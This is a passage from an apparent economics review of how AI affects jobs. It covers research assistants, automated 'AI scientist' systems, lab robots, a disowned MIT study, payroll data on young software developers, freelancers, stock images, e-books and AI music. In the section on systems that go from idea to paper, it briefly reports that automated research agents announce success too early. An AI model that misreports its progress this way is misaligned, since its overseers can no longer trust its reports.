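Research assistance is also how many economists learn the trade. Graduates take assistant posts for a year or two before a doctorate, partly for supervision and a reference letter that helps with admission. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management model how AI affects arrangements like this.

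The juniors in the model have no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. Instead, they accept less than the value of what they produce in exchange for training. Garicano's example, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, is a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews contracts almost for free, the associate has nothing to offer in exchange for being taught. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

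AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more valuable. The effect on training depends on the ratio of an expert's output with AI to AI's output alone. (A later version of the paper compares the expert with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.) If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the senior partner as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter and may stop.

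A simplified version of the model shows why e appears. In it, an expert produces X a year, and trainees can leave at any time and earn whatever they can already produce. The senior partner keeps the trainee's output during training, so the partner has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. If everyone discounts future income at a rate r, the trainee's output can grow at most at rate r, reaching X when training ends. Training that lasts T years therefore starts at an output of X·e^(−rT), and the output the partner keeps is worth X·T·e^(−rT) at the start. Longer training gives the partner more years of the trainee's output, but the trainee starts out less productive. The best length for the partner is 1/r years, so the trainee starts at X/e, or about 37% of an expert's output.

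If AI alone produces less than X/e, the trainee is useful from the first day and the partner's plan doesn't change. If AI produces more, the partner has to teach the trainee up to the AI's level at once, which leaves less knowledge to trade for labour. The partner's gain falls slowly at first. When an expert produces twice as much as AI alone, training is 31% shorter than before, but the gain is only 6% smaller. When an expert produces just 1.2 times as much, training is 82% shorter and the gain is 59% smaller, assuming that AI has not raised the expert's output. Supervision also takes time, so a partner may stop hiring trainees well before the gain reaches zero.

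If economics had already reached that point, professors should be taking on far fewer assistants. The share of papers that credit one has held steady, which suggests that this had not happened by October 2026. The evidence is weak because economics papers often take years, so many of the assistants credited in 2026 must have started before the strongest models existed. Payroll studies of other occupations, covered in the next section, do find less hiring of young workers where AI can do much of the work.

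Unlike law partners, professors usually have their assistants' wages paid by a university or a funder, which may protect the assistants. Many funders count training as one purpose of a grant, so they could keep paying for it even if it no longer saved the professor any time. But they could also decide that research now needs less money. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, warn that policymakers may cut research budgets if academics show that AI can do a large share of the tasks.

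Research assistants may also keep their jobs but learn less from them. Fourie points out that the same line of thanks can cover someone who built a dataset from raw files and someone who checked scripts that a model wrote. The first learns how data go wrong, while the second may learn to check the work without ever having done it. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and others in which people learned to program, some of them with a language model. Average learning did not differ, but those who asked the model for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. So supervisors, if they still have a reason to supervise, can limit the loss of learning by encouraging assistants to ask for explanations.

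*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Shaohui Wang, 2025; not Jiang's co-author) models research assistants who work partly in the hope of a doctoral place. Because the number of places is fixed, admission depends on how candidates rank against one another. If AI lets every assistant produce twice as much, their professors benefit from the extra work, but no more assistants are admitted.

### Systems that go from idea to paper

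Some AI systems now attempt whole research projects, including the parts a professor would do. The best documented is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, which does machine learning research. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes code, runs experiments, draws the graphs and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

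The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team thought none of the three submissions was good enough for it. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit them. The system often produced naive ideas, incorrect code and inaccurate citations. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists problems from four other attempts to automate machine-learning papers. These included drifting from plans, losing track of long projects, announcing success too early and choosing experiments badly.

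These faults are a poor guide to what the systems will be unable to do next year. Yamada and colleagues found that paper quality, as scored by an automated reviewer, rose steadily with newer models, and the models in the workshop test are long out of date. *FARS* (2026) describes another system that, by June 2026, was running in public and taking machine-learning projects from idea to finished paper without human intervention. But a paper produced without help may not be worth reading, and other AI models often judge the quality.

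People still do a good deal of the work around these systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what they do for each system. They give Kosmos, which analyses data for up to twelve hours at a time, a curated dataset and an objective, and experts then assess its statements. They give Google's Co-Scientist a research goal, and it produces a ranked list of hypotheses for people to test in a laboratory.

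### At the laboratory bench

Machine-learning experiments run on a computer, but most sciences need someone to handle cells, chemicals or patients. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, gives several examples of where AI's contribution to research ends. In one, researchers at Imperial College London asked the AI system Co-Scientist how bacteria of different species exchange DNA. In about two days, using only published material, it reached much the same explanation as they had through years of unpublished experiments. One of them, Tiago Costa, compared this to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark. They could tell that the answer was right because they had already done the experiments.

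In a test in July 2026, the AI system Biomni planned an experiment to insert a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. It chose the sequence, designed the assembly, planned how to grow the bacteria and specified how to check the result, but it did none of the bench work. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, compares such plans to a soufflé recipe given to an inexperienced cook. Another system, Kosmos, analyzed a dataset with 30 million rows and overlooked a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After a Stanford geneticist corrected the mistake, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

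If AI makes ideas easier to generate, demand may rise for people who can test them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that as hypotheses become almost effortless to produce, the bottleneck moves to laboratories, materials and clinical trials. A new drug, for example, needs volunteers and years of trials, and the cost of developing one has roughly doubled every nine years despite better software. When testing is the bottleneck, bench scientists complement the AI. Whether they gain depends on funding, since a laboratory that can afford only 50 experiments a year doesn't need more staff when it has a million ideas instead of a thousand.

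Robots could weaken the bench scientist's position. They have done some laboratory work for years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself, and Eve, which screened possible drugs. In September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that an updated Eve, which now uses language models, had made new discoveries about brewer's yeast with minimal human intervention (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). Yeast suits robots because it is cheap and grows quickly. For biomedicine in general, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) finds that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal", because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

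Automated laboratories also need people to look after them. Sisson's (2026) headline describes one such job: *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Another approach is to keep a person at the bench and put the expertise in the machine. LabOS, which 张 also describes, uses smart glasses to watch an experimenter's hands and warns them when something goes wrong. The experimenter stays in control. But if the glasses supply skill that used to take years to learn, more people will be able to do the job, and it may pay less.

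### A disowned study and the evidence on scientists' jobs

For about six months, economists seemed to have excellent evidence on how AI affects laboratory scientists. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials, apparently in a randomised trial. The paper reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product prototypes, with the largest gains among the best scientists. The company had also supposedly dismissed 3% of its researchers, mainly those with poor judgement about the AI's suggestions, while hiring enough others to increase the total.

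Acemoglu and Autor, two highly respected economists, praised Toner-Rodgers's paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor, who had raised concerns with the university, said in the same announcement that nobody should rely on the findings. arXiv later removed the paper. The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode about the study, now carries an editor's note saying that Toner-Rodgers had not responded to a request for comment.

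MIT did not publish its review's findings, citing student privacy law. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post by a materials scientist on the blog The BS Detector, argues that the data were probably invented. That is the blogger's inference, but the post identifies warning signs that readers could have noticed earlier. Few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and it would be strange for one to run a large trial on its staff and give the results to a single first-year student. Nearly every measure also moved clearly in the expected direction, which seldom happens in a real workplace.

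The findings were plausible and matched what many economists already believed, so they spread faster than anyone checked them. Without the paper, researchers lack what appeared to be the best evidence on laboratory jobs, and later work has replaced little of it. Its loss doesn't make the opposite conclusions true. Studies of publications are more reliable, but they count papers rather than jobs. Castellacci and colleagues cite Hao and others' analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. Some of that difference may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

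The closest evidence on scientists' careers concerns AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Structural biologists used to work out these shapes through slow experiments, so AlphaFold2 automated a central part of their job. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu (2026) compared structural biologists with other life scientists before and after AlphaFold2 arrived. The structural biologists published as many papers as before, but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and they moved into different research questions. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited colleagues to use AlphaFold2 successfully.

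Lead authors on protein-structure papers also became more experienced on average. One possible reason is that solving a structure used to be a good first project for a young scientist, and AlphaFold2 has made this work less worthwhile. Another is that experienced scientists from other fields began writing these papers once predictions were easy to get. Only hiring records could show whether laboratories now take on fewer young structural biologists.

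## Software developers and the AI companies' own researchers

Programming is the large skilled occupation in which AI has advanced fastest. Economists can also look for displacement among programmers in payroll and survey records, which cover far more people than the acknowledgements in economics papers. The United States still has more software developers than it did when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but companies have been hiring far fewer young ones. How much of that fall is due to AI is disputed.

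### How quickly AI spread through coding

Programs are text, so AI companies had plenty of material to train on, and a computer can test the results within seconds by running them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites figures showing that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a standard software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. Most of those problems were small repairs to existing programs. Coding therefore passed the capability point around 2024 for small jobs and by 2026 for the day-long tasks that AI can now often finish.

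Software developers adopted AI almost at once. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which found that the share of AI-assisted code in the United States rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports on a survey of 7,258 web developers, who estimated that AI wrote 28% of their code in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Anyone could answer the survey, so it probably attracted keen users of AI.

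The point at which software becomes cheap is harder to date, because cheaper code does not necessarily make software cheap. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the journal article on the GitHub study, estimates that in the United States AI wrote 29% of functions in the programming language Python but raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Experienced developers became more productive, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit.

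People still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that these steps offset much of the gain from faster coding. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Jones's work on research uses a harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. If AI and people count equally in production, infinitely productive AI can multiply output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Output can therefore double with an elasticity of 0.5, but can rise by only 26% with an elasticity of 0.25. This limit would no longer hold if AI also took over reviewing and releasing the code.

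### More developers, but slower growth

Cheaper software can increase demand for developers, as cheaper cloth once did for mill workers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that productivity gains in software lowered prices and led companies to bring out new products, so the number of developers grew even though each unit of software took less labour.

The overall figures fit this account so far. Lemire (2026, *The data does not show mass unemployment*) points out that the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021. Their average pay was also slightly higher, at about $148,000 a year. If the pay figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which was high after 2021, developers could buy less with their pay in 2025 than in 2021.

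In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto looked at growth in the number of coders rather than the total. They identified coding-intensive jobs in the monthly household survey that is also used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The number of coders kept growing after November 2022, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before. To check whether this was because coders worked in industries that were doing badly, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if they had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. Actual employment grew more slowly than that, so something had affected coders in particular, but Crane and Soto could not determine with this method whether it was AI.

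Demand for software may also not keep pace. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps on four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. If people do not use more software, developers could be competing for the same customers. But app stores leave out the software that businesses build for themselves, and that market may have more room to grow.

### Fewer jobs for young developers

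Employment can fall among beginners even when total employment doesn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

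Developers follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows that employment has fallen a lot for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grown for older ones. In a newsletter about the first version of the study, Sivan reports that employment for the youngest developers fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025.

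The first version of the study reported a 13% gap for exposed occupations in general, but it used a different method. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by four percentage points, rather than the six calculated by starting from 13%.

Companies reduced the number of young people they employed mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them. After 2022, young workers in occupations exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did those in other occupations. Base pay hardly changed, though ADP's figures exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

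Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which distinguish users who hand over a whole task from those who work through it with Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users commonly handed over whole tasks, but showed no such decline where they mainly worked with the model. Among workers over 40, employment grew somewhat faster where collaborative use was common. This is consistent with AI substituting for beginners and complementing experienced staff, although the two kinds of occupation differ in many other ways.

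*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

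Junior employment at AI adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Slower hiring explains most of the fall. Adopters also began omitting tasks that AI can do from their advertisements for junior jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a British study that similarly found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

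Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, and linked the answers to government records. By December 2024, earnings and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar people who did not use chatbots. The data rule out average effects larger than 2%, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

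Among the Danish workers, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of other users. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

### Why the Danish results look different

The three studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The American percentages compare one group with another rather than counting lost jobs. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. A fall of 11% among that 57% comes to about half a per cent of all jobs in the sample, which growth elsewhere can easily offset. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) makes a similar calculation for exposed occupations, where workers under 30 are about a quarter of employment,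 so a fall of roughly 8% among them lowers the total by only about 2%.

Dominski and Lee found no rise in unemployment among young workers in these occupations either. This is consistent with a fall in hiring, because official statistics do not count a graduate who never got a first programming job as an unemployed programmer. The Danish survey of workers also misses these graduates, because it follows people who already had jobs.

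But Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces is harder to reconcile with the American results. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a clear difference between American firms that adopted AI and other firms. Labour law probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply as American ones.

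A more likely reason is that the two studies define adoption very differently. Most Danish employers in the exposed occupations had promoted chatbots in some way, while only 3.7% of the American firms had advertised for a specialist to build AI into their work. A company that advertises for such a specialist is probably planning a larger reorganisation. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI could do most of the programming it does now.

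Firms may also have reduced junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon, whether or not they were using it yet. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this is why the fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when the models were still poor at programming. If every firm had the same expectation, adopters and non-adopters would look alike, as they do in Denmark, but they would also look alike if the cause had nothing to do with AI. For the period up to 2024, the Danish comparison is the best evidence against AI as the main cause.

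### Interest rates, taxes and pandemic hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations was already falling during those eight months. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and they can respond by not replacing people who leave.

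Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation. Before adjustment, employment of young workers did 17.9 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap to 17.8 points. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall. The sensitivity measure is imperfect. It uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software companies. Hosseini and Lichtinger ran a different test and found no sign that junior employment at firms that adopted AI responds more strongly to unexpected rate changes.

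A tax change is another possible cause. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct research spending, including software development costs, all at once, which made developers more expensive to employ in the short run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap looks much the same when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. The tax rule therefore cannot explain the fall for young workers in general. But because this test excludes developers, the rule may still account for some of their losses.

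Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took these workers below their relative position before the pandemic. A correction should have stopped near the pre-pandemic level, so overhiring explains the first 13 points much better than the other 17.

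Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have made young graduates less attractive to employers. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, and the data cannot separate these two explanations.

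The size of the gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in a large official survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, which include much of the software industry, and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. The ADP data are therefore more reliable for developers than for the economy as a whole.

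The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and the earlier ones were probably not due to AI. Since then, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers, because the gap has widened as the technology has developed, and companies that adopted it cut junior hiring the most. None of the studies can show how many of the missing jobs would exist without AI.

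### What announcements of AI layoffs measure

News reports often rely instead on the monthly count of job cuts from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. According to the firm's figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), American employers gave AI as the reason for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. The total for 2026 had reached 142,393, up 160% on the same period of 2025. That was 21% of all announced cuts, and two-thirds of the 214,218 attributed to AI since the firm started counting them in 2023.

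These figures record what employers plan and the reasons they give. An announcement may cover jobs that will disappear over several years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A few large plans can also change the monthly count a great deal, so the rise from about 1,300 AI cuts in October to nearly 21,000 in November does not show a matching improvement in AI's ability to replace people.

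A company cutting jobs because of falling sales may find it more flattering to tell investors that it is reorganising around AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes. This would make it easier to check an announcement later against what the remaining staff do.

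The count also excludes hiring. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts all announced cuts in November at 75,321, but total employment fell by only 6,000 that month because other employers were hiring (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). It was still a weak month, since economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment was just 4%. More importantly for young developers, the count excludes reduced recruitment, which the payroll studies found was the main way young people were losing work.

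Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts between January and November, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier. Total cuts fell by 41% over the same period, but more than half of that drop came from government, which had cut unusually many jobs in 2025. The technology figure is a poor measure of what is happening to programmers because it includes salespeople, recruiters and managers, and leaves out developers at banks, shops and manufacturers.

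The November report may be most informative about which employers blamed AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said they included insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Employers outside the technology industry are at least planning to need fewer people, though how many jobs they will cut is uncertain.

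### The companies that build the AI

Research staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should be among the first to feel the effects of automation, since AI already writes most of the code there. The mathematical results of 2026 show how much one of their researchers can now produce, but not whether the companies employ more or fewer researchers.

The labour-market studies cannot fill the gap, because ADP removes firms' names from its data and Hosseini and Lichtinger mainly report averages across more than 10,000 firms that adopted AI.

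Total headcount could also mislead, because a fast-growing company may hire more researchers while needing fewer for each project. A better measure would be researchers per project, or the share of new researchers who come straight from university.

Computing capacity may also limit hiring. Researchers test most ideas about AI by training or running models, so compute can become a bottleneck, as testing already is in laboratory science. That would make people who are good at choosing experiments more valuable and people who mainly write the code for those experiments less valuable.

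The best-known recruits fit this pattern. Alpöge, Bubeck and Tsimerman had all made their names before AI could do research mathematics. The companies still want researchers like them, but they could hire such people while taking on very few graduates.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Figures on how many junior researchers and engineers Anthropic hires each year would help check that forecast.

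## Illustrators, musicians and writers

Many illustrators, musicians and writers are self-employed and sell their work piece by piece, so they don't appear in the payroll records that show what happened to young programmers. People in these fields may have an advantage over programmers, because some people care a great deal who wrote a song or painted a picture, while a company that needs working code seldom cares who wrote it. Machines can now produce acceptable songs, pictures and prose for almost nothing. How much paid work this leaves depends on how many buyers want something made by a person, and whether they can tell it apart from something made by a machine.

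### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in April and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Some of the earliest evidence on artists' and writers' pay comes from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers there from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, and did the same for designers, image editors and artists before and after the image generators' release.

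Relative to the comparison group, monthly jobs fell by 2% for writers and 2.1% for image workers, and monthly earnings fell by 5.2% for both. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $200 a month on the site, so it was probably a side income for many of them.

The 2% figure may understate the loss of jobs. Most freelancers get no new job in most months, and Hui and colleagues handled these zeros with a formula that makes the result hard to read as a percentage. They also report that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and that writers who found work got about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply a loss of roughly 14% of jobs.

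Hui and colleagues found that a good record did not protect freelancers, whether measured by past earnings, number of past jobs, success rate, hourly rate or the skill level of earlier jobs. Some estimates suggest that top freelancers lost more than others, though many are too imprecise to be sure. One possible reason is that AI helps weaker writers most, which narrows the gap in quality. Another is that the best freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much.

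In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted the jobs that clients posted on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. According to The Decoder, posts fell by 30% for writing, by 21% for software and web development, and by 17% for graphic design and 3D modelling after the image generators appeared.

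A freelancer who loses one kind of work may find another. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers in which total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT's release, while established freelancers changed what they applied for. University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that, across more than three million job posts, demand fell for copywriting, simple programming and translation (covered in the next section) and rose for some other skills. A copywriter with no other skill to sell could therefore lose income even when total freelance earnings hold steady.

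All these studies concern early models, which were much worse than those of 2026. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up by staff at OpenAI and Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations sampled but only 1.3% of Upwork posts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts in general. Over the next year, their share of Upwork posts fell by almost another third.

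Art and illustration lost about a tenth of its share in that last year, while video and animation grew to 10% of all posts. Chin and colleagues think clients still hire people for work that requires specialised tools or a finished product. Of 63 categories, 43 fit a pattern in which work that was common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work that was less common gained share. Posts that involve AI offered budgets about 52% larger than other posts in the same category and month, so freelancers who can use AI to deliver a whole project may be doing well.

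Both companies have an interest in showing that freelancers and AI go well together. The study also reports shares of a market where posts were falling overall, so a category can gain share without gaining jobs. Low use of ChatGPT for video is weak evidence that AI isn't replacing people in video work, because clients may make videos with other programs.

Freelancers who use AI won't necessarily earn more. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, cites an experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and improved the results by 18%. The Bangladeshi freelancers look for clients in wealthier countries, and far more people want these jobs than can get them. When everyone in such a market gets faster, clients are likely to take much of the gain through lower prices.

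Broader statistics show less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, by Christos Makridis, compares more and less exposed artistic occupations in the United States. It finds little sign of falling earnings through 2023 and mixed results for employment. But it measures exposure to language models, so we can learn little from it about the effects of image generators. Averages for whole occupations can also hide losses among people who lived on small commissions.

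### An image marketplace that let AI in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies artists who sell finished work on one of the largest stock-image websites. Businesses, bloggers and journalists subscribe to such sites to get pictures for articles and advertisements. Every image costs the same, and the artist gets 33% of the price, which is $1 an image on a plan that costs $30 a month for ten images.

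In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and it put the policy into effect six months later. For copyright reasons it still refused AI images that showed real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare search terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images were allowed, with brand names such as Starbucks, where they weren't. They used 1,841 search terms and more than three million images. These are the estimated monthly changes from the seventh month onwards:

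| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | −22% |
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |

The paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for new images and 39% for sales, because it reads logarithmic estimates directly as percentages.

The market grew when production became cheaper, as the market for cotton cloth once did. But buyers partly replaced human-made images with AI ones, so people who worked without AI lost sales even as the market grew. Sales of their images fell by more than the number of people selling them, so those who remained sold about an eighth less each, and the site's fixed prices kept them from charging more to make up for it. The 22% fall in the number of sellers may include illustrators who stayed but switched entirely to AI, because the study counts only people who sell images made without it.

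Sellers began cutting back before any AI images were allowed. In the six months after the announcement, they produced about 14% fewer non-AI images. Companies that hired fewer junior programmers while the models were still poor at programming may also have been acting on expectations.

Buyers got more choice, as AI images tended to differ from those already on the site. The overall variety of new images rose, although variety among images made without AI fell slightly. AI displaced human artists least in markets for pictures of people. This may be because the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. A photographer can get one from a model, but someone who generates a face may find it harder to rule out a resemblance to a real person.

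Goldberg and Lam could not see sales records, so they measured sales by whether each image had ever sold. They consider this a close substitute because buyers prefer images nobody has used before.

### More books, and less money for each

Amazon lets anyone publish an e-book at almost no cost. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, when they reached about 300,000, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Amazon said its own figures did not show that much growth, but would not share them (FlowingData, 2026).

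More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, but readers used them much less than other books. Reimers and Waldfogel now estimate that the large increase in new titles benefited readers only modestly. In January, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they estimated that the long-run gain could be a quarter to a half of what readers get from the book market. They also found that authors who were publishing before language models arrived have kept up their output of books without AI.

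Those authors may still be earning less from each book. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the novels with daily sales data. Novels whose text was more than a quarter AI-generated made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

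The paper found that for novels with no AI text, revenue per book in the first 90 days after release fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres. It also reports that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold from early 2023 to early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Those totals are harder to interpret because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it started almost empty and would have grown many times over even without AI. Comparing books over their first 90 days avoids this problem.

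The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived last and was used least, and where revenue per book rose by 35% for books written without AI. This fits the idea that AI books are taking money from human authors, though genres can also rise and fall for other reasons. Human authors also had a smaller lead in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that pays authors from a shared pool when readers borrow their books. Most music streaming services also pay from a shared pool.

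### AI music and the royalty pool

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

AI tracks can make up a large share of uploads but a small share of streams because they are easy to make, and one person can upload thousands without finding a listener. More music doesn't give people more time to listen, and they usually find new songs through recommendations, playlists or artists they already like. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for their low share of streams. That share is therefore a poor guide to what people would hear on a service that recommended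 AI music.

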